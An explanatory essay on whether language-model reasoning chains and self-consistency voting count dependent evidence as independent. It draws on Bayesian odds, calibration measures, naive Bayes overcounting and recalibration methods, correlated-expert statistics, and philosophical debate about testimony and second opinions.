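# Do AI reasoning chains count the same evidence twice? Dependence, confidence and voting in language models

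## The question, and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work on a hard question by writing out many intermediate steps before they answer. They often go back over those steps, and the software around a model may run the whole process several times and compare the results. All of this can make an answer look better supported, but the support comes from one model and one prompt (the text that the model receives). Several pieces of evidence with a common origin generally provide less support than the same number with separate origins. Statistics, the philosophy of testimony and, more recently, experiments on the models themselves can help answer whether models and their readers allow for this common origin.

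A pharmacist asks a model whether two drugs are safe to take together. The model writes forty steps, checks its reasoning twice, finds no mistake and answers yes. The pharmacist's software then asks the same model the same question ten more times, starting fresh each time, and eight of the ten answers are also yes. How much surer should the pharmacist be than after one short "yes"? The long argument, two checks and eight matching answers may justify less added confidence than they seem to, because they could all be affected by one false claim about one of the drugs in the model's training text. The forty steps may rest on that claim, the checks may miss it, and most of the fresh attempts may start from it again.

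### Chains and samples

A *reasoning chain* is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got the models of the time to write such chains by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each ("5 + 6 = 11"). Current models write chains without examples, sometimes for many pages. A *re-check* is a step in which a model tests or repeats reasoning it has already written.

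At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software can either take the most probable token or draw one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different chains. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced *self-consistency*, which samples several chains from one model and returns the most common answer, ignoring the steps. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes this as the default way to combine chains when there are no correct answers to check against.

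The original work illustrates the method's appeal with a word problem. Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? One sampled chain subtracts both end stretches from 60. Another puts the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20. Both reach 25, whereas the chain made of the most probable tokens fails to account for the second stop and gives 40. Wang and colleagues compare this to how people grow more confident when "multiple different ways of thinking lead to the same answer". Their method relies on the hypothesis that correct chains tend to agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic slips, which scatter over many wrong answers, but less obvious when the same false belief affects every attempt.

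### Odds, and when evidence adds up

To ask how much surer the pharmacist should be, one needs a scale for evidence. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse at 7-to-5 to win, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), has a probability of 7/12. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

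odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the pharmacist's model answers yes for two thirds of the safe drug pairs and for one third of the unsafe ones. A single yes then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it moves even odds to 2:1, a 67% probability that the pair is safe. A no has a likelihood ratio of 1/2.

*Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2, evidence that doubles the odds adds one unit, or bit. Arbital's online primer *Bayes' rule* gives an example that starts at 50% and adds five independent pieces of 2:1 evidence. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. These steps shrink even though each piece of evidence is equally strong, while the log-odds rise by one bit each time.

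On this arithmetic, the ten fresh attempts contribute eight bits for "safe" and two against. The net six bits give odds of 64:1, or a probability of 98%. The calculation is correct only if the attempts are conditionally independent.

Two reports are *conditionally independent* if, once one fixes the truth of the matter, an error in one says nothing about an error in the other. A parent takes a child's temperature with two thermometers from different makers. The readings rise and fall together, because both follow the child's temperature, and this is what makes them useful. The condition concerns their errors. Say that the child's temperature is in fact 37.0 degrees and the first thermometer reads half a degree high. If that gives the parent no clue about whether the second will read high as well, the two readings are conditionally independent, and in symbols

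P(A and B | truth) = P(A | truth) × P(B | truth)

where A and B are the two readings and the bar means "given". Now let the parent use the first thermometer twice, and let its sensor be faulty. It will read high again. The second reading does guard against a misread display, which is an error of another kind, but it leaves the fault in the sensor exactly where it was.

A parent who treats the repeated reading as a second opinion is *overcounting*, or giving dependent evidence the weight it would have if it were independent. The habit of overcounting is called *correlation neglect*, and researchers have measured it in people and in models. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators into a probability that a system is conscious, acknowledges that its own calculation risks overcounting because many of the indicators share a common cause.

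Dependence ranges from full independence to exact copying. Statisticians express its degree as an *effective number*, the number of independent reports that a set of dependent ones is equivalent to. A pharmacist who treats the ten attempts as ten independent reports arrives at 98%, while one who treats the same ten as a single report that on balance favors yes stays near 67%.

### Calibration and overconfidence

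Whether a model's confidence is too high is a separate question, and settling it takes a collection of answers. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated system that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 of them right. *Overconfidence* means that the stated probabilities are higher than the share of answers that are right. A single confident mistake does not establish it, because a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers to which it gives 90%.

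The usual summary figure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The experimenter sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 24 right, so its accuracy is also 0.6. The ECE weights each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by the group's share of the questions, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the weights correct for the unequal sizes of the groups. Without them, a handful of odd answers could dominate the result.

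ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it does not by itself separate overconfidence from underconfidence. It can also be zero when a model's confidence gives no hint about which answers to distrust, as when 70% of its answers are right and it attaches 0.7 to every one. The *Brier score* also reflects how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed it for weather forecasts. In its common form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The model that always reports 0.7 scores 0.21, while one that reported 0.9 for each right answer and 0.1 for each wrong one would score 0.01.

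### Three measures of confidence

So far "confidence" has been a single number. For a language model there are at least three candidates, and they need not agree.

*Stated confidence* is the probability or grade that a model gives in words or numbers when someone asks how sure it is. *Answer-token probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its final answer, given everything written before them. *Agreement* is the share of samples that give the most common answer, and only this measure requires more than one chain. Agreement can also mean the share of different models that agree. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected all three measures on multiple-choice questions. They asked the model for a percentage, rescaled the probabilities of the four option letters to sum to one, and calculated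 the share of ten sampled responses that chose the most common option. They also studied hedges such as "probably", which are another form of stated confidence.

The pharmacist's model might, without contradiction, state 95%, give the word "yes" a probability of 0.99, and reach an agreement of 0.8. The 0.99 deserves particular caution because it is the probability of "yes" given everything written before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studies this dependence by holding a model's answer fixed and changing only the text before it. In a long chain, that text is the argument for the answer. If the fortieth step reads "so the combination is safe", then "yes" is very nearly the only fitting continuation, and the model could give it a probability close to one even if a fresh chain would quite often have ended in "no".

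Agreement between samples avoids that problem because each sample starts from scratch, but it shows only what the model tends to answer. The *modal answer* is the answer a model gives most often to a question, right or wrong. Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would measure the modal answer's share more precisely, but it would not show whether that answer is true.

### Where overcounting could occur

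Dependence can arise in the prompt, among other places, when the model has to weigh material that comes from outside. The pharmacist might paste in three web pages that all say the drugs are compatible but derive from one leaflet. Messages from other AI systems can be dependent in the same way. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or an upstream tool may supply much less independent information than three separate messages suggest.

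A single reasoning chain may take in no outside material. The same model writes each step with all the earlier steps in its context. Rechecking can catch a slip, as a second look at the thermometer can catch a misreading, but it can also repeat the premise that caused the error and confirm the wrong answer. A step that follows from earlier ones is harder to weigh than a copied web page, because a calculation can be informative without adding a new observation.

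Votes across chains are the third place, and here the word "independent" can be confusing. Fresh samples for one fixed prompt are independent draws, as *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out, provided that the chains do not branch from a shared beginning or reuse the same random numbers. But this independence is conditional on the model and the prompt. The pharmacist, who does not know beforehand how this model tends to answer this question, needs the chains to be independent given the truth about the drugs. Three chains that end in yes suggest that the model leans towards yes, so the fourth will probably end in yes too, whether or not the drugs are safe.

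Who might overcount depends on where the evidence is repeated. When a prompt contains copies of the same report, the model may become too confident with each copy. Within a reasoning chain, the overcounting can be done by the model, which writes its final answer with every re-check in view, or by a person who finds forty steps more persuasive than four. With votes, it happens when a person or program converts "eight of ten" into a degree of belief as if ten separate experts had voted. The model ordinarily doesn't overcount votes, because no chain has access to the others, and a program that only tallies the answers and returns the winner doesn't either, because it attaches no probability to the result. Professional analysts can also overcount votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) concerns panels of models that judge which of two responses is better. It contrasts a statistical test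 that treats every judge's vote as a separate observation with one that treats each pair of responses as a single observation. The first test overcounts if the judges err together, however well each judge performs.

### Overconfidence without overcounting

Overcounting cannot be inferred from overconfidence alone, because overconfidence has other causes. Guo and colleagues studied networks that classified images and documents without writing reasoning chains or taking votes, and many were still overconfident. The study links the problem to large model capacity and weak regularization (the restraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In language models, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may also contribute.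 Terranova and colleagues cite earlier work on how this stage can damage calibration, since the reward models used in it tend to favour confident answers.

The two errors can also occur separately. Overconfidence is an error in the level of belief, while overcounting is an error in how much belief changes when dependent evidence arrives. For example, a model might start at even odds and receive one report with a likelihood ratio of 4, which justifies a probability of 80%. If the model moves to 95% and stays there when a copy of the report arrives, it is overconfident but correctly gives the copy no weight. If it instead moves to 67% on the first report and to 80% on the copy, it has counted the copy as new evidence, even though its final probability is correct and would pass any calibration test.

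An experiment on overcounting therefore has to vary repetition while holding the information constant, and it has to establish how far belief should move. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) does this with an artificial world. A hidden fact is either true or false, two sources report on it with a known reliability, and each source issues three further reports with a known error rate. The correct probability can be calculated for any pattern of reports, and copying or paraphrasing a report doesn't change it. The experimenter can then compare how far a model's log-odds move with how far the reports justify moving them.

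## How counting dependent evidence as independent inflates a probability

Long before language models, programs for sorting documents or choosing which customers to write to added up evidence as if every piece were independent. The best known is the naive Bayes classifier. Its arithmetic is simple enough to show exactly where overcounting happens, and researchers have measured the effects on real data since the 1990s.

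### The naive Bayes calculation

A classifier assigns an item to a class, such as "spam" or "not spam", on the basis of its features, which for an email might be the words it contains. To build a naive Bayes classifier, one counts how often each feature occurs in each class in a set of labelled examples. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, set out the rule. For each class, the program multiplies the overall frequency of the class by the frequency, within that class, of every feature the item has. It then picks the class with the largest product. With two classes, one can divide one product by the other and take logarithms, which gives a sum:

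log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(feature | class) ÷ P(feature | other class)]

The *prior* odds are the odds before anyone looks at the features, and the *posterior* odds are the odds afterwards. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of one feature's likelihood ratio.

Say that one email in five is spam, so the prior odds are 1:4. The word "prize" is eight times as frequent in spam as in other mail, and "winner" is four times as frequent. For an email with both words, naive Bayes gives odds of 1/4 × 8 × 4 = 8:1, or 89%. But the two words tend to turn up together. The exact rule for two features is

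P(A and B | class) = P(A | class) × P(B | A, class)

and its last factor is the frequency of "winner" among messages of that class that already contain "prize". Naive Bayes uses the frequency of "winner" among all messages of the class instead. The two are the same only if the features are conditionally independent. If "winner" is in fact equally common in spam and in other mail once "prize" is present, then it contributes a likelihood ratio of 1, and the correct odds are 2:1, or 67%. Domingos and Pazzani note that features are seldom independent within a class, which is why people call the assumption naive.

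### One report, counted several times

Exact copying is the extreme case. A source is right 70% of the time, whether the claim in question is true or false, and a reader starts from even odds. One favorable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and takes the reader to a probability of 0.70. Two websites then reprint it. Given the original, the reprints would read the same whether or not the claim was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the correct probability is still 0.70. A reader who takes all three for independent reports multiplies the odds by 7/3 each time:

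0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 ÷ 0.370 = 0.93

Five copies counted as independent give a probability of 0.99, and ten give 0.9998. Counting *k* copies this way multiplies the evidence by *k* on the log-odds scale, so the error on that scale grows with *k* without limit.

A reader who counts copied reports as independent would do better to ignore them. Over many claims, each with one report in three copies, this reader is 93% sure of the favored answer but right 70% of the time. The resulting Brier score is 0.26, where lower is better. Ignoring the reports and always answering 50% would score 0.25, and giving the single report its proper weight would score 0.21.

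Many words in an ordinary document give nearly the same evidence, though few are exact copies. A news story containing "pitcher" probably also contains "inning", which adds little once "pitcher" has identified the subject as baseball. *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates* (Bennett, 2000) presents evidence that the probabilities from naive Bayes approach zero or one exponentially as documents get longer. This happens because log-odds grow roughly in proportion to the number of words. If the words of a text favor one topic by a tenth of a bit each on average, a hundred words give odds of about a thousand to one, and two hundred give about a million to one. These odds would be right if every word brought new information, but many do not, so the estimates, as Bennett puts it, "grow too quickly". Bennett tried a formula that slows the growth, with parameters fitted to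 the data.

### Why decisions often survive, and when they flip

Naive Bayes can still classify well despite such errors. Domingos and Pazzani tested it on 28 data sets, on subjects from heart disease to voting records, randomly splitting each into training and test examples twenty times. Its average accuracy was 79.1%. Three more sophisticated programs, which learned decision trees, learned rules or compared new cases with stored ones, averaged between 76.2% and 77.6%. Naive Bayes was more accurate than the decision trees on 19 of the 28 data sets.

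To check whether the data sets contained much dependence, Domingos and Pazzani measured how strongly pairs of features depended on each other within each class. Many of the data sets had substantial dependence, and the average degree of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes performed relative to any of the three algorithms it was compared with.

Their explanation is that a classifier only has to put the probability on the correct side of one half. If the true probability of a class is 0.51 and naive Bayes puts it at 0.99, the estimate is terrible but the choice is the best available. They also worked through a case with one copied feature. Feature A suggests the positive class with probability *p*, feature B is an exact copy of A, and feature C independently suggests the positive class with probability *q*. With the two classes equally common, one should choose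 the positive class when

*q* > 1 − *p*

whereas naive Bayes, which in effect counts A twice, chooses it when

*q* > (1 − *p*)² ÷ [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

For *p* = 0.6 these thresholds are 0.40 and 0.31, so naive Bayes chooses wrongly only if *q* is between them. The two rules give different answers in just under a tenth of the area covering all possible combinations of *p* and *q*.

That tenth consists of cases in which the evidence conflicts and the copied evidence is on the weaker side. For example, suppose the reader sees three copies of one favorable report from the 70% source, while two other sources, equally reliable and independent, report against the claim. The correct odds are 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 3/7, a probability of 0.30. A reader who treats all five reports as independent counts three in favor and two against, and wrongly concludes that the claim is probably true, with a probability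 of 0.70.

Copies can also outweigh justified initial doubt. If a claim starts with a probability of 20%, one favorable report raises it to 37%, but three copies of that report, counted as independent evidence, raise it to 76%.

If the prior is even and all the evidence points the same way, counting copies as independent evidence doesn't change which answer is more probable. It may still change what someone does, because many decisions require a probability well above 0.5. A pharmacist who wants to be 95% sure that two drugs are compatible before telling a patient so should not rely on one report that gives a probability of 0.70. Five copies of that report, counted as independent, would give an apparent probability of 0.99 and exceed the pharmacist's threshold.

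*Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) measures the cost of this kind of error in money. The data came from a charity's appeals to past donors, about 5% of whom gave again. A letter cost $0.68, so the charity should write to someone only if the probability of a donation times its expected size was more than that. For an expected gift of $20, the threshold is a probability of 3.4%. Ranking donors correctly by their probability of giving isn't enough, because a less likely donor might give more.

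Zadrozny and Elkan trained naive Bayes on 95,412 records and tested it on another 96,367. It ranked the donors well, but its scores were too extreme, which they attribute to positive correlation between the features. Until the probabilities were corrected, using the features earned less than ignoring them. Acting on the uncorrected scores earned $9,531 on the test records, whereas writing to everybody would have earned $10,560. Giving every donor the same 5% probability, and so selecting on expected gift alone, would have earned $12,252.

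### Repairing the probabilities

Zadrozny and Elkan corrected the naive Bayes probabilities with a method called *binning*. They sorted the training examples by score and divided them into ten groups of equal size. They then used a new person's score to place them in a group, and took the share of that group who had donated as the person's probability of donating. This raised the profit from $9,531 to $14,642 without changing the classifier, close to the $14,741 of the best method in the study, which used a decision tree.

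Binning is a crude form of a *calibration curve*, a function that converts a program's score into a corrected probability. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared two smoother or more flexible forms on ten learning methods and eight two-class problems. They trained the models on 4,000 cases and fitted the curves on 1,000 others. For each model, they also plotted the average predicted probability in each of ten bins against the share of cases in that bin that were positive. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal of this plot.

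Naive Bayes gave an inverted S-shaped curve, steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Uniform copying produces this shape. If every report arrives in three copies, a predicted 0.93 corresponds to a true 0.70 and a predicted 0.07 to a true 0.30, while 0.50 is correct. The true probability therefore changes slowly across most of the range and quickly near zero and one. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, gave probabilities too close to 0.5. The neural networks of 2005 were well calibrated, unlike many of the larger ones that Guo and colleagues examined in 2017.

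*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *A* and *B*:

corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*A* × score + *B*))

One chooses *A* and *B* to make the known outcomes in a separate calibration set as probable as possible. Platt devised the method for support vector machines, another kind of classifier, whose scores are not probabilities. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it improved naive Bayes too, although an S is clearly the wrong shape for correcting an inverted S. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, report that such a curve can easily make the probabilities worse on the heavily skewed scores of naive Bayes, and they propose a different family of curves. Part of the trouble is the scale of the scores. If the formula takes the log-odds (in natural logarithms) rather than the probability, then *A* = −1/3 and *B* = 0 divide the log-odds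 by three, which exactly undoes the threefold copying.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Zadrozny and Elkan used it in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (2002), which also extended calibration from two classes to several. The standard algorithm sorts the calibration cases from lowest to highest score and assigns each its outcome, 1 or 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the algorithm merges the two into their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. For example, outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The resulting staircase can follow an inverted S or any other rising shape.

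This flexibility requires data. With fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration cases, Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression for all nine learning methods that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared in this way, because isotonic regression fitted chance patterns in the sample. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was always at least as good. Calibration greatly improved naive Bayes's predictions, but they add that it cannot fully correct them.

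### What one curve cannot do

A calibration curve takes only the score as input, so it can correct for overcounting on average, but not for differences in how much overcounting went into each score.

Two claims start at even odds. Three independent sources, each right 70% of the time, support the first. One such source, repeated three times, supports the second. Naive Bayes gives both claims a probability of 0.93, which is correct for the first, but the second should be 0.70. Any function of the score must give both claims the same probability. If the two kinds of claim are equally common at that score, the best function gives 0.81, which is about 0.11 too low for the first kind and 0.11 too high for the second.

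The corrected program is nevertheless perfectly calibrated, since 81% of the claims scored 0.81 are true, and its expected calibration error is zero. An auditor who checked only that error would find nothing wrong. The curve would also become inaccurate if copying became more common. If three quarters of the claims scored 0.81 rested on copies, only 76% of them would be true.

Naive Bayes can also rank claims in the wrong order. Suppose a third claim is supported by two independent sources, so its correct probability is 0.84. Naive Bayes ranks it below the second claim, whose copied report gets 0.93 but should get only 0.70. Isotonic regression cannot reverse this order. *Getting More Out of Small Data Sets* points out that the method relies on the classifier ranking the examples correctly. Naeini and Cooper (2018) relax that requirement in *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble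 of piecewise linear regression models*. A calibration curve that can fall as well as rise could put the third claim above the second, but it would still give the first and second the same probability.

In the charity's data, every donor had values for the same seven fields, so the overlap between fields was probably similar from one donor to the next. This may be one reason a single curve did so well. The prompts people give a language model vary more. One might contain three separate investigations, and another three versions of the same press release. If the model stated the same confidence for both, a single recalibration curve would adjust them identically. To distinguish them, the correction also needs an estimate of how many separate sources each prompt contains.

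### Partial dependence and the effective number

Most sources fall between exact copies and full independence. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calculates how much information such sources provide for numerical estimates when their errors follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to several quantities). In the simplest case, *k* sources have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they move together exactly.

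Since the sources are interchangeable, the best way to combine them is to average them. The variance of the average error is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by *k*²:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] ÷ *k*

The average of *n* independent sources has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number:

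*n* = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0 this is *k*, and with ρ = 1 it is 1, as for the copied report. In between, it levels off quickly:

| Correlation of errors | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Adding sources whose errors have correlation ρ can raise the effective number of independent sources only up to 1/ρ. Each source's error, with variance σ², is the sum of a part that all the sources share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own. Averaging more sources shrinks the separate parts toward zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging a million sources reduces the variance no more than averaging two independent ones.

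Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains the result geometrically and describes what one more correlated expert usually contributes as "very little". Assuming equal correlations keeps the formula simple, but the general point doesn't depend on that assumption. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that one can sometimes calculate an exact effective number for dependent experts, and in other cases only upper and lower bounds.

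The formula also gives the size of the overcounting. Suppose the sources' readings center on one value if a claim is true and on another if it is false. If the errors are normal, the log-odds justified by the average reading are inversely proportional to the variance of that average. Someone who assumes independence uses too small a variance and so overstates the log-odds by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. For ten sources with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. If the readings justify moving from a probability of 0.50 to 0.70, someone who treats them as independent will arrive at 0.99.

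*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects measurements of the correlation between experts' forecasts. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, the average correlation was 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Put into the formula as ρ, 0.60 makes the thirteen people at *Time* worth 1.6 independent forecasters. But the formula needs the correlation between errors, not forecasts. Good forecasters agree partly because they track the same facts, so their forecasts can be correlated even when their errors are not. The true number could therefore be higher than 1.6. In Broomell and Budescu's model, much of the correlation comes from the cues experts use, which carry overlapping information. Shared training adds to it by leading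 experts to give the same cues similar weights.

### Dependence that strengthens evidence

The formula also applies when ρ is negative. Two sources whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 have an effective number of 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. When one source's estimate is too high, the other's tends to be too low, so averaging them cancels more of the error than averaging two independent sources would. Treating these two as independent would undercount the evidence.

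The same thing can happen with yes-or-no reports. Two newspapers with opposite political loyalties each get 70% of stories right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same story 9% of the time. But the bias that leads one paper to print a falsehood usually leads the other to deny it, so both are wrong only 5% of the time and both are right 45% of the time. When both papers confirm a story, the likelihood ratio is 0.45/0.05 = 9, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.90. Treating their errors as independent would give 0.84.

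Large groups can't benefit much from negative correlation. The variance of an average cannot be negative, so the common correlation among *k* sources cannot be lower than −1/(*k* − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten sources. A less correlated source can still be a better addition to a group than a more accurate one. Broomell and Budescu cite a 1978 analysis in which Hogarth found that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is worth more than adding those with the best individual records.

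## When a second report adds support

In a passage on memory in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. This is a plain case of overcounting, because the second copy, like a website's reprint of a report, would carry the same story whether or not it was true. A rival paper with its own reporter might have printed something different if the story were false. Gardiner (2023), in *Corroboration*, describes corroborating evidence as reducing the remaining ways one could be wrong. A second copy can rule out an error caused by a smudged figure, but it would repeat any mistake the reporter made.

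### Goldman's condition

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives an exact test for when a second opinion adds support. He considers a layperson who can't directly judge a dispute between two experts and is tempted to side with the one more colleagues agree with. His counterexample is a guru whose followers adopt every opinion the guru holds. The followers are right exactly as often as the guru, so the layperson can't dismiss them as unreliable. Some methods of pooling opinions give weight to anyone who does better than chance, and under these methods each new follower would move the layperson further toward the guru's view.

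Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is the product of two ratios:

P(X believes it | true) ÷ P(X believes it | false)

P(Y believes it | X believes it, true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X believes it, false)

The first ratio measures how strongly X's opinion alone supports the claim, and the second measures how much support Y adds. Goldman's condition is that the second ratio must be greater than 1, which means that, given that X believes the claim, Y must be more likely to believe it if it is true than if it is false. If Y is equally likely to follow X's opinion in either case, Goldman calls Y a *non-discriminating reflector* of X, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Even someone with only a 40% chance of repeating what X says is a non-discriminating reflector if that chance is the same for true and false claims.

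Suppose X is right 70% of the time and the listener starts from even odds, so X's report alone gives a probability of 0.70. The table shows the probability when different people agree with X.

| Second person | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Ratio added | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Follower who repeats 40% of X's claims | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |
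| Checker who catches half of X's errors | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Independent witness, right 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.84 |

The checker works only from X's reasons, never overturns a correct conclusion and catches half of the mistakes. The checker's agreement is still worth nearly as much as an independent witness's. It would be worth more than the witness's if the checker caught more than four in seven mistakes, because an independent witness sometimes contradicts X when X is right.

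Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can be useful. Y may reach the belief independently of X, as when two people see the same event or run separate experiments. Y may also start from X's reasons, but think of objections that X never considered and manage to answer them. In both cases, Y's opinion is useful because Y could have avoided the belief if X had been mistaken.

A layperson often can't tell which of these situations applies, and Goldman concludes that counting experts is unjustified in many disputes. A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or depend less on one another. He adds that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them. In a comment that Goldman reports, John Pollock suggested a more permissive default, which is to count experts and assume that Y's opinion has no bearing on X's once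 the truth is fixed, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This seems reasonable for strangers who witnessed an accident, but it is a poor default for news stories, where copying is common and rarely disclosed.

### Can a follower still add weight?

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument, which he calls the non-independence principle. It holds that if a listener knows that two believers are wholly dependent, the second believer should not change the listener's view at all. Alves and Posselt reconstruct Coady's case in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate. On their account, Goldman's calculation treats the first expert's reliability as fixed, but a listener usually has to estimate it, and followers can provide evidence of it. If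 sensible people who know a forecaster's record rely on the forecaster, their trust is a reason to believe tomorrow's forecast. They may know nothing about weather and still be good judges of forecasters, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise.

Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues to trust, so a layperson could reasonably side with the majority.

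An example shows how much this can add. A listener thinks an expert is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right 50% of the time. The expert's report then gives the claim a probability of 0.70. A follower endorses the report without examining it, but has looked into the expert's record. The follower endorses 80% of what a good expert says and only 20% of what a useless one says. The endorsement therefore raises the probability that the expert is good from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of the claim from 0.70 to 0.82.

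Coady is right that such a follower adds support, but the example also satisfies Goldman's condition. The follower ignores the merits of the claim, yet good experts make fewer false claims, so for the listener the endorsement is about twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The follower would be a non-discriminating reflector only for someone who already knew how good the expert was. A second follower who judged the expert separately would raise the claim's probability to 0.88, but no number of followers could raise it above 0.90, because even a good expert is wrong one time in ten.

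An instrument can also gain credibility when it repeats a result. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes an analysis by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that compares repeating a test on one device with using two devices. Two devices normally confirm a hypothesis better. But if nobody knows whether a device works, repeated positive results suggest that it isn't just producing noise, which can make repeating the test more valuable than using a second device.

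Coady extends his defense to rumors. People tend not to pass on what they find implausible, so a widespread rumor has been filtered many times, and he holds that belief in it usually becomes more justified as it spreads. Alexandra objects that a claim can seem plausible to a group because it fits the group's other false beliefs. For example, false stories that Jews committed ritual murder spread in medieval Europe among people already disposed to believe them. Workplace rumors, however, tend to be accurate and to become more so, and Alexandra points out that colleagues have a stake in the truth and often know who is reliable. In Goldman's terms, filtering by colleagues stops more false rumors than true ones, which may not happen when people pass on whatever suits a shared prejudice.

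Jennifer Lackey goes further than Coady. According to Christensen and Lackey's (2013) *Introduction* to a collection of essays on disagreement, she argues against the assumption that several peers count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. *Peers* here are people who know the relevant evidence and arguments about equally well and are equally good at assessing them.

*Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) explains Lackey's argument through a logic exam. A student who cannot solve a problem peeks at the answers of three equally good classmates. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have another, but Chad copied Beth. For Lackey, whether Chad's agreement adds support depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, looked into whether she is reliable, or would have refused an answer that clashed with what he knew, he relied on her *autonomously*, and his agreement adds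 something. If he would have copied any answer at all, his belief is irrational. He is then not Beth's peer, and the student can discount his answer for that reason, without any principle about dependence. Lackey concludes that no rational peer's opinion is worthless merely because it depends on someone else's.

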